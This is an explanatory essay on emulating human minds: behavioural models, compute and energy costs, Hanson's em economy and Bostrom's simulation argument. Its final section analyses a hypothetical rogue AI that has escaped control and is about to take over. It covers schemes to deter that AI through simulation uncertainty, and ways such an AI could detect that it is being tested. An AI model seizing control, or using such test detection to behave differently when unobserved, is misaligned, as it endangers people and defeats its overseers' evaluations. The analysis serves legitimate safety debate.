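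Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes a "super-resolution" hypothesis that a network that has to match all these signals at once might infer brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, rivalling recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported a somewhat encouraging earlier result. A model of one mouse's visual cortex predicted the types and positions of thousands of neurons and the connections between them, and electron microscope images of the same tissue confirmed the predictions. But the mouse researchers had recorded individual neurons, which no scanner outside the skull can do.

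Mesa reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Its data, about 140 hours per volunteer, are far too sparse to copy a person. If all of those hours were fMRI, with one image a second of a brain divided into 1.2 million cubic millimetres, they would produce about 600 billion numbers, or one for every 165 synapses. Neighbouring numbers would also largely repeat one another. The helmet records faster but has far fewer sensors, so using it wouldn't help much.

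The project doesn't aim to copy individuals, however. Daniel Yamins, one of its researchers, wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. Passive recordings alone can't answer that, because it is a question about cause and effect. The team plans to test its model on new conditions and other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. Those tests would show whether the model predicts scans well, but not whether it predicts the effects of treatment.

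### What a million agents would cost

Behavioural models need little enough computing power to run in very large numbers. *Generative Agents* (2023) described a simulated town called Smallville, where 25 invented characters passed on news and made friends. Over two simulated days, the share of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. *GenSim* (2024) reported a platform that could run more than 100,000 agents.

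Park and colleagues' interviews allow a rough estimate of the cost of doing this with real people. A transcript of 6,491 words is about 8,700 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a model can answer one question as that person for about 4 cents. Asking 100,000 simulated people one question each would cost about $4,300, and asking a million about $43,000. Gathering the data would cost far more. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, so interviewing a million people would take $60 million in payments alone.

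An agent that lives through a simulated day needs many more answers. Suppose that it makes a decision every ten minutes for 16 hours, or 96 a day, and that the model processes the whole transcript each time. Park and colleagues' best survey results came from a model with 27 billion parameters, and such a model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × 27 billion × 8,700 tokens × 96 decisions ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a day

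That averages about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s over 24 hours. A million such agents would need 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which about 500 H100 processors could supply at their theoretical peak. In practice, it might take two or three times as many. Storing the processed transcript instead of reprocessing it each time would reduce the number considerably, while longer memories and conversations would increase it.

Even the least demanding whole-brain emulation, at about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would use as much computing as more than 10,000 of these agents. The agents need so little because each one does little, and nothing happens in it between decisions. Adding more agents doesn't correct errors they all share, such as being too rational, because those errors remain in the average.

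### Rebuilding someone from records

Some people want to use behavioural models to preserve themselves. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) propose writing a book-length description of a living person and putting it into a language model's prompt. The person then talks to the model, corrects its mistakes and extends the description. Turchin and Sitelew call this the only immortality technology that works, but predicting what someone would say is very different from keeping that person alive.

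*Sideloading* mainly argues that some facts about a person predict far more than others, so someone who writes down the most predictive facts first can reach high fidelity with a finite list. The shortened interviews lend this some support, since a fifth of the text gave about three quarters of the improvement over demographic facts. But accuracy levelled off well before it matched how consistently people repeat their own answers.

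If a simulation is built from records after a person dies, that person can't correct its mistakes. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, a post on LessWrong, describes an attempt to model a man after his death from 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific writing, his mother's memories and a few recordings. The full file is 4,000 pages long, or about 3 million tokens. Its makers turned it into an agent with goals and a long-term memory. They report that the agent often forgets things, keeps returning to his unfinished doctorate and needs manual correction every day. Better software could fix the forgetting, but it couldn't fill the gaps in the file.

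Future records could be much richer. *Behavior Cloning for Alignment and Immortality* proposes recording huge amounts of first-person video and training models to imitate the people who record it. The table compares how much data various records would hold with the 0.8 petabytes needed to store 100 trillion synapses at 8 bytes each.

| Record | Assumptions | Size | Compared with the synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
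| Two-hour interview | 6,491 words of 6 bytes | 39 kilobytes | 1 / 20 billion |
| Kiriluk's file | 3 million tokens of 4 bytes | 12 megabytes | 1 / 67 million |
| Every word spoken in 75 years | 15,000 words a day | 2.5 gigabytes | 1 / 320,000 |
| Sound of 80 years awake | 16 hours a day, 8,000 bytes a second | 13 terabytes | 1 / 60 |
| Video of 80 years awake | 16 hours a day, 500,000 bytes a second | 840 terabytes | About equal |

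The last row does not establish that a lifetime of video holds enough information to determine a brain, or that all the words a person ever spoke fall short by a factor of hundreds of thousands, though it might seem to imply both.

The video contains far less information about the person than its file size suggests. An hour of film of an office wall takes up plenty of storage but reveals almost nothing about whoever was looking at it. Turchin, replying to the video proposal, argued that most such footage has so little useful information that a short text description could replace it. A record's usefulness depends on how much it narrows down the possible brains, which can't be determined from its file size.

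The figure for the synapses is similarly inflated. Eight bytes per synapse is a convenient amount of storage, but a synapse's strength may carry only a few bits of information. Much of the wiring also follows a plan that all humans share. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, so whatever genes specify about the brain takes at most about a millionth as much storage as the full list of synapses. Chance and experience determine the rest, and much of that may not affect character, since a person's synapses change every day without friends noticing a different person.

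### How many minds would fit the same records?

The case for reconstruction is strongest if the details that make someone recognisable are few and tend to show in behaviour. A shy person is shy on thousands of occasions, so a record that misses most of them still reveals the trait. Letters, photographs, DNA and other people's memories can each rule out possibilities that the others leave open. A future AI system might also draw much better inferences from the same material than today's models.

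The case against simulating a person without a scan of the brain's wiring is that people keep many things to themselves. Suppose a dead woman's records don't reveal 100 private facts, each with two possible answers, such as whether she once regretted her marriage. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of answers, and each could correspond to a different mind. A very good model with a 70% chance of guessing each answer correctly, independently of the others, would get about 70 right, but its chance of getting all 100 right would be 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

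More computing power wouldn't help, because the records a person leaves don't contain the missing information. A future AI trying to recreate someone it had never scanned, whether as a kindness or to carry out a threat, would face the same limit. It could create one or many of the people who might have left those records, but it couldn't tell which was the right one.

How much a reconstruction's errors matter depends on its purpose. One that gets 70 of 100 private matters right might comfort a grieving family and would probably seem convincing in most conversations. But as a copy of the woman's mind, it would hold false beliefs about 30 things she knew for certain. Living people can reduce such errors by answering questions now, although they can't report what they have never noticed about themselves.

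Kiriluk's case may one day allow a direct test, because his brain is stored frozen. If the tissue has kept its structure and scanning ever becomes good enough, researchers could build an emulation from it and ask both versions about something the 4,000 pages don't mention.

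## How many human minds could be run at once?

If someone had a working emulation of a human brain today, the world's AI processors could together run roughly a thousand copies of it at natural speed. The far larger numbers in the literature describe what the laws of physics allow, which is a poor guide to what anyone could build soon or would pay for.

### What today's processors could run

An estimate posted on LessWrong in 2026 puts the hardware for one emulation at the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, with 20,000 as the central figure. At a rental price of $2 per processor per hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. The post cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, which would be enough for 5,000 emulations if nobody used the hardware for anything else.

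By the author's own account, an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, so the inputs need checking. They start from the more detailed of the two brain models that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed. The number of processors depends on memory, because the machine has to hold the state of every synapse whether or not a spike is arriving there:

- At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes.
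- The extra variables needed for learning roughly double this, to about 5 petabytes.
- Storing the numbers less precisely reduces it to about 3.5.
- Discarding the weakest synapses reduces it to about 2.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 of them, which the post rounds down to 20,000.

The last reduction is the least certain. Many synapses are very weak, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model works without them, and some of a person's memories may depend on them. A model that keeps them all needs about 44,000 processors. According to the post, the learning variables may also need full precision, which would raise the total to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 processors, well above the top of the post's range.

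The arithmetic would take about 5,000 H100s if the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, so the other three quarters of the 20,000 processors are needed only for their memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, puts the production cost of this kind of memory at $10 to $20 per gigabyte and the average price of an H100 at about $25,000. Two petabytes of memory would therefore cost $20 to $40 million to make, whereas 20,000 H100s cost $500 million. A machine designed for emulations would have much more memory per processor. Using Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory, reduces the number needed to about 14,000.

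Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* puts the number of processors in early 2026 at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) gives Epoch AI's count as about 20 million chips, enough for 1,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the total may reach 30 to 40 million by the end of 2026, enough for 1,500 to 2,000 emulations. The forecast in the LessWrong post therefore looks reasonable so far.

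Nobody would devote all 20 million H100-equivalents to emulations. One percent of that computing power would run ten emulations. The largest single site by computing power, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, and could run about 55.

These counts also use the wrong unit, because emulation depends on memory. As Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains, an H100-equivalent measures how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform. An H100 and an H200 therefore count the same, although the H200 can hold nearly twice as much of a brain. Counting gigabytes instead would probably raise the number of emulations somewhat, but not tenfold.

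### Why emulations wouldn't run much faster than life

The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and every processor has to finish one step before any can start the next. To run at natural speed, they have to finish each step within 100 microseconds. With 20,000 processors, each handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating those takes about 11 microseconds at the H100's theoretical 16-bit speed.

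| Speed compared with life | Time for each step | Left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | Nothing |

The remaining time has to cover the synapses and the messages between processors, so the LessWrong post estimates that emulations will reach at most about five times natural speed. At that speed, an hour of thinking would cost $8,000 instead of $40,000, because the same machine would do five hours of thinking in each hour it ran.

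Even this looks optimistic, because the mouse cortex model on Fugaku ran at about 1.5% of the machine's theoretical speed. At that efficiency, updating the neurons would take about 760 microseconds per step, and the emulation would run seven to eight times slower than real time.

Adding processors would help, since each would have fewer neurons to update, and the processors could spread their messages over several steps, as CerebroSim does. But a signal in an optical fibre travels only about 200 metres in a microsecond, so a very fast emulation would need a compact machine.

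### Eight billion minds

Running as many minds as there are people alive would take 160 trillion H100-equivalents, at 20,000 per mind. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind gives a far lower total, because one H100 can in theory perform about that many 16-bit operations a second.

Colossus 2 uses 946 megawatts for its computers, or about 850 watts per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add at least a fifth, bringing the total to about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere.

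| For eight billion minds | 20,000 H100-equivalents each | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Compared with 20 million today | 8 million times | 400 times |
| Power | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ watts | 8 × 10¹² watts |
| Compared with world electricity | 46,000 times | 2.3 times |
| Compared with sunlight reaching Earth | 92% | 0.005% |
| Rent for a year at $2 an hour | $2.8 million trillion | $140 trillion |

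With today's processors, running eight billion emulations on Earth would be impossible. Each would need 20 megawatts, a million times as much power as a brain uses. Together they would use nearly as much power as the planet receives from the Sun, and all of it would end up as heat.

The world could conceivably build the hardware in the second column, although renting it would cost more than the world's annual economic output of roughly $120 trillion. But Carlsmith's figure isn't for emulations, so those eight billion minds needn't be copies of anyone. The 80 gigabytes on an H100 would leave less than a hundredth of a bit for each of a person's 170 trillion synapses. Such a mind could reproduce a particular person only if nearly all the detail in that person's wiring were unnecessary.

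### How far could better hardware go?

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy for erasing one bit in 1961:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An ordinary circuit erases many bits in a single floating-point operation. If it erases 10,000, the LessWrong post's central requirement of 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes to:

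6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second × 10⁴ bits × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 17 watts

At Landauer's limit, an emulation would, by coincidence, use about as much power as a brain. Eight billion emulations would need 140 gigawatts, or about 4% of the world's electricity. The limit leaves room for a millionfold improvement on the 20 megawatts each emulation would need today. Engineers may never get close to the limit, since circuits use extra energy to work quickly and reliably. On the same assumption about erased bits, an H100 running at its theoretical speed uses about 35,000 times the minimum energy.

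Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid nearly all erasure by keeping its intermediate results, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backwards to clear its memory. An emulation would still have to erase its old state as it ran. Overwriting all 2 petabytes 10,000 times a second would take at least half a watt, compared with 17 watts for the ordinary circuit. But reversible computers need extra steps and have to run slowly to save energy, and engineers have built only small reversible test chips.

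In his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom estimates that simulating a human mind would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so this computer could run at least 10²⁵ minds at once.

He also estimated how many operations it would take to simulate every human mind in history, and gave the answer as 10³³ to 10³⁶. A footnote lists his inputs, but they multiply to more than that:

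100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second = 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations

The published range is therefore about fifteen times too low. The error makes little difference to his conclusion that the planet-sized computer could do the job in less than a millionth of a second, since the corrected time is at most 15 millionths of a second.

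The speed of that computer is a more serious problem. If each operation erased just one bit, an Earth-sized ball performing 10⁴² operations per second would have to glow at about 6,900 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to shed its heat. To stay at room temperature, the computer would have to spread its mass over about 12,000 times the Earth's surface area, and it would need about 16,000 times the power that the Earth receives as sunlight. Reversible computing would reduce both requirements. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the full speed, since a computer a billion times slower could still simulate all of human mental history in about four hours.

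In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that surrounded a star like the Sun with solar collectors would have about 10²⁶ watts, enough for 10⁴⁷ operations per second if its computers ran close to Landauer's limit. At his figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second for an emulation, the civilisation could run 10²⁹ emulations at once using one star. He then supposed that its probes spread at 99% of the speed of light and reached 2 × 10²⁰ stars, each of which shines for 10¹⁸ seconds. This gives at least 10⁸⁵ operations in total, enough for 10⁵⁸ human lives of 100 years.

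The multiplication is right this time, but the total assumes that each operation erases about one bit. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, the star could run 10²⁵ emulations and all the stars together could support 10⁵⁴ lives, 99.99% fewer. Nothing in known physics rules out numbers of this size. They reflect how much energy stars give off and are not evidence that anyone will use it to run human minds.

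### Would the world cost more than the minds?

None of these totals include an environment for the minds to see or touch. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza considered simulating three environments: the whole visible universe, the Earth in full detail, and a coarser Earth that would still agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that can fly through the planet. He concluded that each would require an impossible amount of energy for a computer in any universe with the same physics as ours.

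For the detailed Earth, he used the theoretical maximum information an object of its size and energy can contain, about 10⁷⁵ bits. Erasing that many bits once, even at the temperature of deep space, would take about 2.6 × 10⁵² joules, more than the energy contained in the mass of 100,000 suns.

The calculation rules out copying the planet particle by particle, but a simulator who only wants people to have ordinary experiences can compute much less. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that the simulation can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and needs only a compressed description of distant stars. He estimated that a person's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second. People observe neutrinos crossing the Earth only through instrument readings, which the program could produce directly.

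By this method, simulating the surroundings takes much less computation than simulating the minds. A program that divided the lowest 100 metres of air above the whole Earth into one-metre blocks and spent 1,000 operations on each block 1,000 times a second would need about 5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Eight billion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, so the air would add less than 1%. Each person would also need a simulated body and an individual view of the world, which could add another 50% by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

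This shortcut makes it hard to keep the simulated world consistent. If a geologist drills into a rock nobody has examined, the program has to invent its contents, make them agree with every other rock that people have studied, and store them afterwards. It also has to detect when someone is about to look closely. Bostrom answers that a simulator who can read people's beliefs could spot a mistake, then edit their memories or rewind a few seconds. No one has worked out how much computation this supervision would take, so his estimate for human history is best read as a minimum.

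Still, simulating human experience would take far less energy than simulating a full physical copy of our world. At Landauer's limit, with 10,000 erased bits per operation, even the higher corrected figure for human mental history comes to about 4 × 10²⁰ joules, which is less energy than humanity uses in a year. Even if the supervision multiplied that by a trillion, the total would be far below Vazza's figure. His argument against a full physical copy is strong, but it does little to rule out a simulation of human experience.

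### Cheaper versions of the same person

Simulating a mind would take less computing power if a smaller program could do the same job as an emulation. AI developers often use distillation, which means training a small neural network to imitate a large one. Someone could run a full emulation, record what it does and train a smaller network on the recordings. The LessWrong post's central figure for an emulation is 600 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so distillation may greatly reduce the computing power needed.

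In the best case, the brain divides neatly into regions. Each small network could then learn from the spikes going in and out of one region, and the emulation would supply training data very quickly. If the network can learn only from what the emulated person says and does, the data arrive much more slowly.

Long-term behaviour is the hardest to distil. To learn how someone's beliefs and memories change over a year, the network may need training data from an emulation run for that full year, perhaps many times under different conditions. At $40,000 an hour, simulating one year at natural speed costs about $350 million. If emulations are conscious, producing this data also means putting a person through a year of life.

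A distilled mind might also be only a behavioural model, which could fail in new situations. It is unknown how much distillation could reduce the computing needed for a faithful copy, and the LessWrong post gives no figure.

Two other ways to save hardware keep the full brain model. In the first, copies of one person share most of their stored data, since they start with identical synapses, and keep separate records only of what each has learned since. This would reduce the memory per copy but not the arithmetic. If every copy still needs 5,000 H100s for calculation, sharing could at best raise the number of minds that could be run worldwide today from 1,000 to 4,000. The gain would shrink as the copies learned different things.

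Pausing saves much more, because a stopped emulation needs only storage. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 2 petabytes costs $40,000 a month, the same as running the emulation for one hour. An owner could keep several hundred people in storage for the price of running one, though only the running ones would be thinking at any given moment.

### What would anyone pay for?

The economist Robin Hanson made the most detailed attempt to answer this question in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He assumes that brain scans, cell models and computers all become good enough to emulate a brain within about a century, and that emulations arrive before any other kind of AI that can do most human jobs. Employers could then copy their best workers as often as they liked, and competition between the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. Hanson expects trillions of emulations,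 mostly copied from fewer than a thousand people, in an economy that doubles every month or so.

Hanson's typical emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a biological brain. Under the brain model in the LessWrong post, running one such emulation would take more than two million H100s at their theoretical speed, about twice the capacity of Colossus 2, and would leave only a fraction of a microsecond per step for passing messages. Hanson is describing much later hardware, so this doesn't refute him. But the economy he describes can't begin until an hour of emulated work costs less than an hour of human work.

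The LessWrong post uses $200 an hour for a senior professional, which is 200 times less than $40,000. Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement takes about 13 years. However, the trend is for arithmetic performance, and an emulation mainly needs memory, whose price may fall more slowly.

Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive before capable AI is now harder to defend. AI systems already do some professional work, while nobody has faithfully emulated even a fly's brain. By the post's estimate, the 20,000 processors needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An employer who needs a report written or a program tested would choose the AI models, even if the emulation were twice as good. If emulations arrive after such AI, the mass market for them in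 Hanson's book will probably never develop.

People might still pay for an emulation because they want that particular person. At $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, a billionaire could pay to go on living in some form, and a research institute could run an emulation for a few weeks to study memory. Demand of this kind could support dozens of emulations, and perhaps millions with cheaper hardware, but it gives no reason to expect 10²⁵.

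Running the largest numbers of emulations would require someone who controls the energy of a star and wants to use part of it to run human minds. Just one millionth of the star's output could run 10¹⁹ emulations, even if each operation erased 10,000 bits. That is more than a billion for every person now alive.

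## Could an AI have reason to spare people because it might itself be in a simulation?

An AI could have reason to spare people because it might be in a simulation, but probably only if it had to give up very little to do so. If an AI that has escaped human control and is about to take over the world suspects that its world is a test, and that whoever runs the test rewards AIs for leaving humans alone, it has a selfish reason to leave them alone. The idea developed from an argument about whether people live in a simulation.

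### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom's 2003 paper doesn't conclude that we live in a simulation. It concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives long enough to run detailed simulations of its ancestors.
2. Almost no civilisation that could run many such simulations chooses to.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

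The argument works by counting. Let *s* be the fraction of civilisations that survive long enough, *w* the fraction of those that want to run simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, then:

fraction of people in simulations = *swN* / (*swN* + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 survives, one survivor in 100 wants to run simulations, and each of those runs a billion. Then *swN* is 10,000, and 99.99% of all people live in simulations. *N* could be enormous, so the fraction stays low only if *s* or *w* is almost zero. Bostrom thought it sensible to divide confidence roughly equally among the three statements.

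He needs one more step to turn the fraction into a probability for oneself. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, writes this "bland indifference principle" as

Cr(SIM | *f* = *x*) = *x*

where Cr is a person's degree of belief, SIM is the claim that she is in a simulation, and *f* is the fraction of people who are. Bostrom compares it to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it, someone who hasn't taken a genetic test should put her own chance of carrying it at 30%.

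The main objection is that people may have better information about whether they are simulated than the fraction of minds that are. About 10% of people are left-handed, but someone who knows which hand she writes with shouldn't put her own chance of being left-handed at 10%. In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that specific information about oneself should override general proportions. Bostrom meant his principle of relying on the fraction only for people without such information, so the dispute is over whether we have any. On some theories of evidence, a person who sees her real hands has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if their experiences feel the same.

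Birch objects that Bostrom is selective in doubting what we know about our own bodies while trusting what we know about the physical limits of computers. If we live in a simulation, its physics may tell us little about the computers running it.

The number of simulated people also matters only if some of them have the same evidence as someone asking whether they are in a simulation. A trillion simulated medieval farmers would give a woman with a smartphone no reason to think that she is simulated. But someone could build a simulation to match what a particular observer sees, and this would be easier to do for an AI than for a person. An AI is already a program, so others can copy it exactly and control all its input. The copy needn't be conscious, as long as it makes the same calculations.

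### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

Self-locating uncertainty is not knowing which of several similar situations one is in. In 2004 Adam Elga applied the idea to Dr. Evil, a villain who learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him in identical surroundings. The duplicate's creator will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate.

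In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on the SL4 mailing list that people use the same uncertainty to deter an AI. In his scenario, by 2040 people have built either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose goal is to compute some number to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

Nelson suggested making a public promise in advance. If the friendly AI arrives, people will later ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it thinks it is about to destroy humanity. If the copy goes ahead, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If the copy makes itself friendly and finds a harmless way to compute the number, they will let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise on the internet couldn't be sure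 that it wasn't the copy.

He also offered a version in which people would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, then act as if they had made that one.

*Things that could go wrong* (2007), a post on a blog about this idea, calls it a "possible" and "last" line of defence because so much could go wrong in persuading an AI that it might be in a simulation. The blog also reports that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion, and suggests that he probably wouldn't give in if he were in Evil's place. Another early objection is that a rogue AI could change its own code to ignore its simulators' promises before it looked at the outside world.

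Bostrom discussed this idea in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". He pointed out that it might work even if nobody ran any simulations. If an AI thinks most worlds matching its observations are simulations that reward cooperation, it may cooperate even though it could take over the world. An AI that needs only modest resources to satisfy its goals would be especially easy to capture this way, because it gains little from taking over.

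### Matolcsi's offer of ten planets

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes offering the AI a reward instead of a threat. He supposes that some civilisations keep control of their AIs and spread across a large part of the universe. They use a little of their wealth to simulate societies like ours that are about to build a powerful AI, and watch what happens when the AI takes over.

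To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people alone. Before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, it must also rewrite its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it complies, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it gets at best a computer to run on.

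The reward depends on how well the AI behaves. Matolcsi would give the AI two planets if some people survived in freedom, and up to twenty if it also improved the Earth in ways he approved of. He would deduct something for each person it killed.

A civilisation lucky enough to survive gives up resources because it wants other civilisations, in worlds where the AI really has won, to survive too. It can't reach those worlds or send them anything, so the bargain relies on acausal reasoning, in which each side chooses based on what the other would do, without any physical contact. Matolcsi admits that his post's title is misleading, because the plan involves no trick.

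### When sparing people pays

Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in a simulation that rewards mercy, *R* the reward, and *C* what mercy costs the AI if it isn't in a simulation. For now, ignore every other kind of simulation. The AI does better by sparing people if

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In Matolcsi's example, *R* is ten planets and *C* is one, the Earth. At *p* = 50%, an AI that spares people gains five planets on average and loses half a planet. The AI breaks even at *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. If *p* is 1%, the reward has to exceed 99 planets for the AI to gain by sparing people.

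In this inequality, a tenfold larger reward has the same effect as a tenfold smaller cost. But the simulators have a limited budget and must pay in every simulation. Suppose that a fraction *q* of civilisations survive and each survivor runs *N* simulations, while an AI takes over each of the rest. For every 1 − *q* AIs that have really taken over, there are *qN* in simulations. If an AI treats all these cases as equally likely to be its own, the condition becomes:

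*q* × *N* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If a surviving civilisation runs *N* simulations and gives the AI a reward of *R* in each, it gives away *N* × *R* in total. Matolcsi accepts that, for an AI that maximises its expected resources, a million simulations that each give ten planets are no more persuasive than one that gives ten million. With fixed resources, the civilisation gains nothing by offering a larger reward, because it can then run fewer simulations, but asking the AI to give up less always helps.

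The table shows the minimum total that each surviving civilisation would have to give up, calculated from this condition. The "reachable universe" is everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to.

| What sparing people costs the AI | If half of civilisations survive | If 1% survive | If one in a million survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 1 planet | 99 planets | 1 million planets |
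| One year's delay | A hundred-millionth of the reachable universe | A millionth | 1% |
| Half the reachable universe | Half | 50 times all of it | 500,000 times all of it |

A million planets is a tiny share of the resources of a civilisation with 2 × 10²⁰ stars, the number Bostrom used. But if people asked for half the universe, the bargain would fail unless more than a third of civilisations survived, even if the survivors handed over everything they had.

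The second row matters because the AI may lose more from delay than from giving up the Earth. The quickest way to colonise space might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, about one five-billionth of the total. Competition from expanding aliens could raise the loss to a hundred-millionth, the figure in the table. Matolcsi thinks survivors could compensate the AI for that. The AI might need the time for planning anyway, or be able to build its factories on Mars.

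The bargain gives people much less protection while the AI is still fighting for control. If bombing a country raised the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, that would be worth a hundredth of the reachable universe, so a deduction from its ten planets wouldn't deter it. Matolcsi concedes this and doesn't regard his plan as a substitute for preventing a takeover.

### What if the AI doesn't want the reward?

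An AI might reason that nothing in a simulation is real, and so act as if it were in the real world. Matolcsi's offer would still give an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible a reason to spare people, because it could fill the ten real planets with paperclips. But an AI that only wanted to control one particular building on Earth would have no use for distant planets.

An AI might also refuse to take seriously the idea that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with this attitude could take over, but he also notes that some very shrewd political operators would never act on a simulation argument. Many people have heard Bostrom's argument without changing anything they do.

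An AI that cares only about its own survival may be easier to bargain with. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. If it kept power but spared people, he would give it a 50% chance, and if it harmed them needlessly, at most 25%. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that it is in such a simulation, and that it would survive for certain in the real world whatever it did. Its overall chances are then:

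- 100% if it hands over power
- 55% if it keeps power but spares people
- at most 32.5% if it harms them

The number of simulations does matter to this AI, because each one makes it more likely that the AI's own survival is at stake. But Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards punishing such an AI for disobedience as a threat, and expects a sensible AI to ignore threats.

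### Could it tell that it was in a test?

Soares also thinks that an AI would easily recognise any simulation people could build today. The real world contains far more computing power than a simulation inside it, so the AI could look for signs of that power, such as the answers to problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check. It could also make clever trades and see whether the stock market reacted as a market with millions of human traders would.

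Matolcsi agrees about today's simulations, but his simulators would have the resources of many galaxies and could alter the AI's sensor readings. They would also be testing an AI that had only just become able to take over, and it would forfeit the reward if it started looking for proof.

Such an AI might still calculate, by reasoning alone, that civilisations like ours almost never survive, in which case almost nobody would be around to run the simulations. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could tamper with this calculation, though he isn't sure that it would be ethical. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* goes further and proposes simulations in which the simulators delete evidence of the outside world even from mathematics and logic.

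This last idea is hard to assess. Changing the result of one calculation could create contradictions elsewhere, and hiding them all might require controlling most of what the AI thinks. An AI edited that heavily might no longer reason like the unsimulated AI that the test is supposed to influence.

### Other simulators might want something else

Soares asks why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. This resembles a standard objection to Pascal's wager, that one god might punish what another rewards.

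Let *p*₁ be the probability of a simulation that rewards mercy with *R*₁, *p*₂ the probability of one that rewards killing with *R*₂, and *u* the probability that the AI isn't in a simulation. It should now spare people if

*p*₁ × *R*₁ > *u* × *C* + *p*₂ × *R*₂

Suppose both kinds of simulator give a reward of ten planets, and sparing people still means giving up one. If *p*₁ is 30%, *p*₂ is 20% and *u* is 50%, the AI compares an expected 3 planets for sparing people with 2.5 for killing them, and spares them. If *p*₂ rises to 30% and *u* falls to 40%, it compares 3 with 3.4 and kills them. Reducing what the AI gives up by sparing people hardly helps in the second case, because 3 of the 3.4 planets come from the reward for killing them. Simulations that give no reward either way don't affect the comparison.

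One commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that a victorious AI could also run simulations, so that its younger self would expect to get away with killing everyone. Matolcsi replied that running them would take relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to outbid humans. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values every planet equally would never give up many planets for one.

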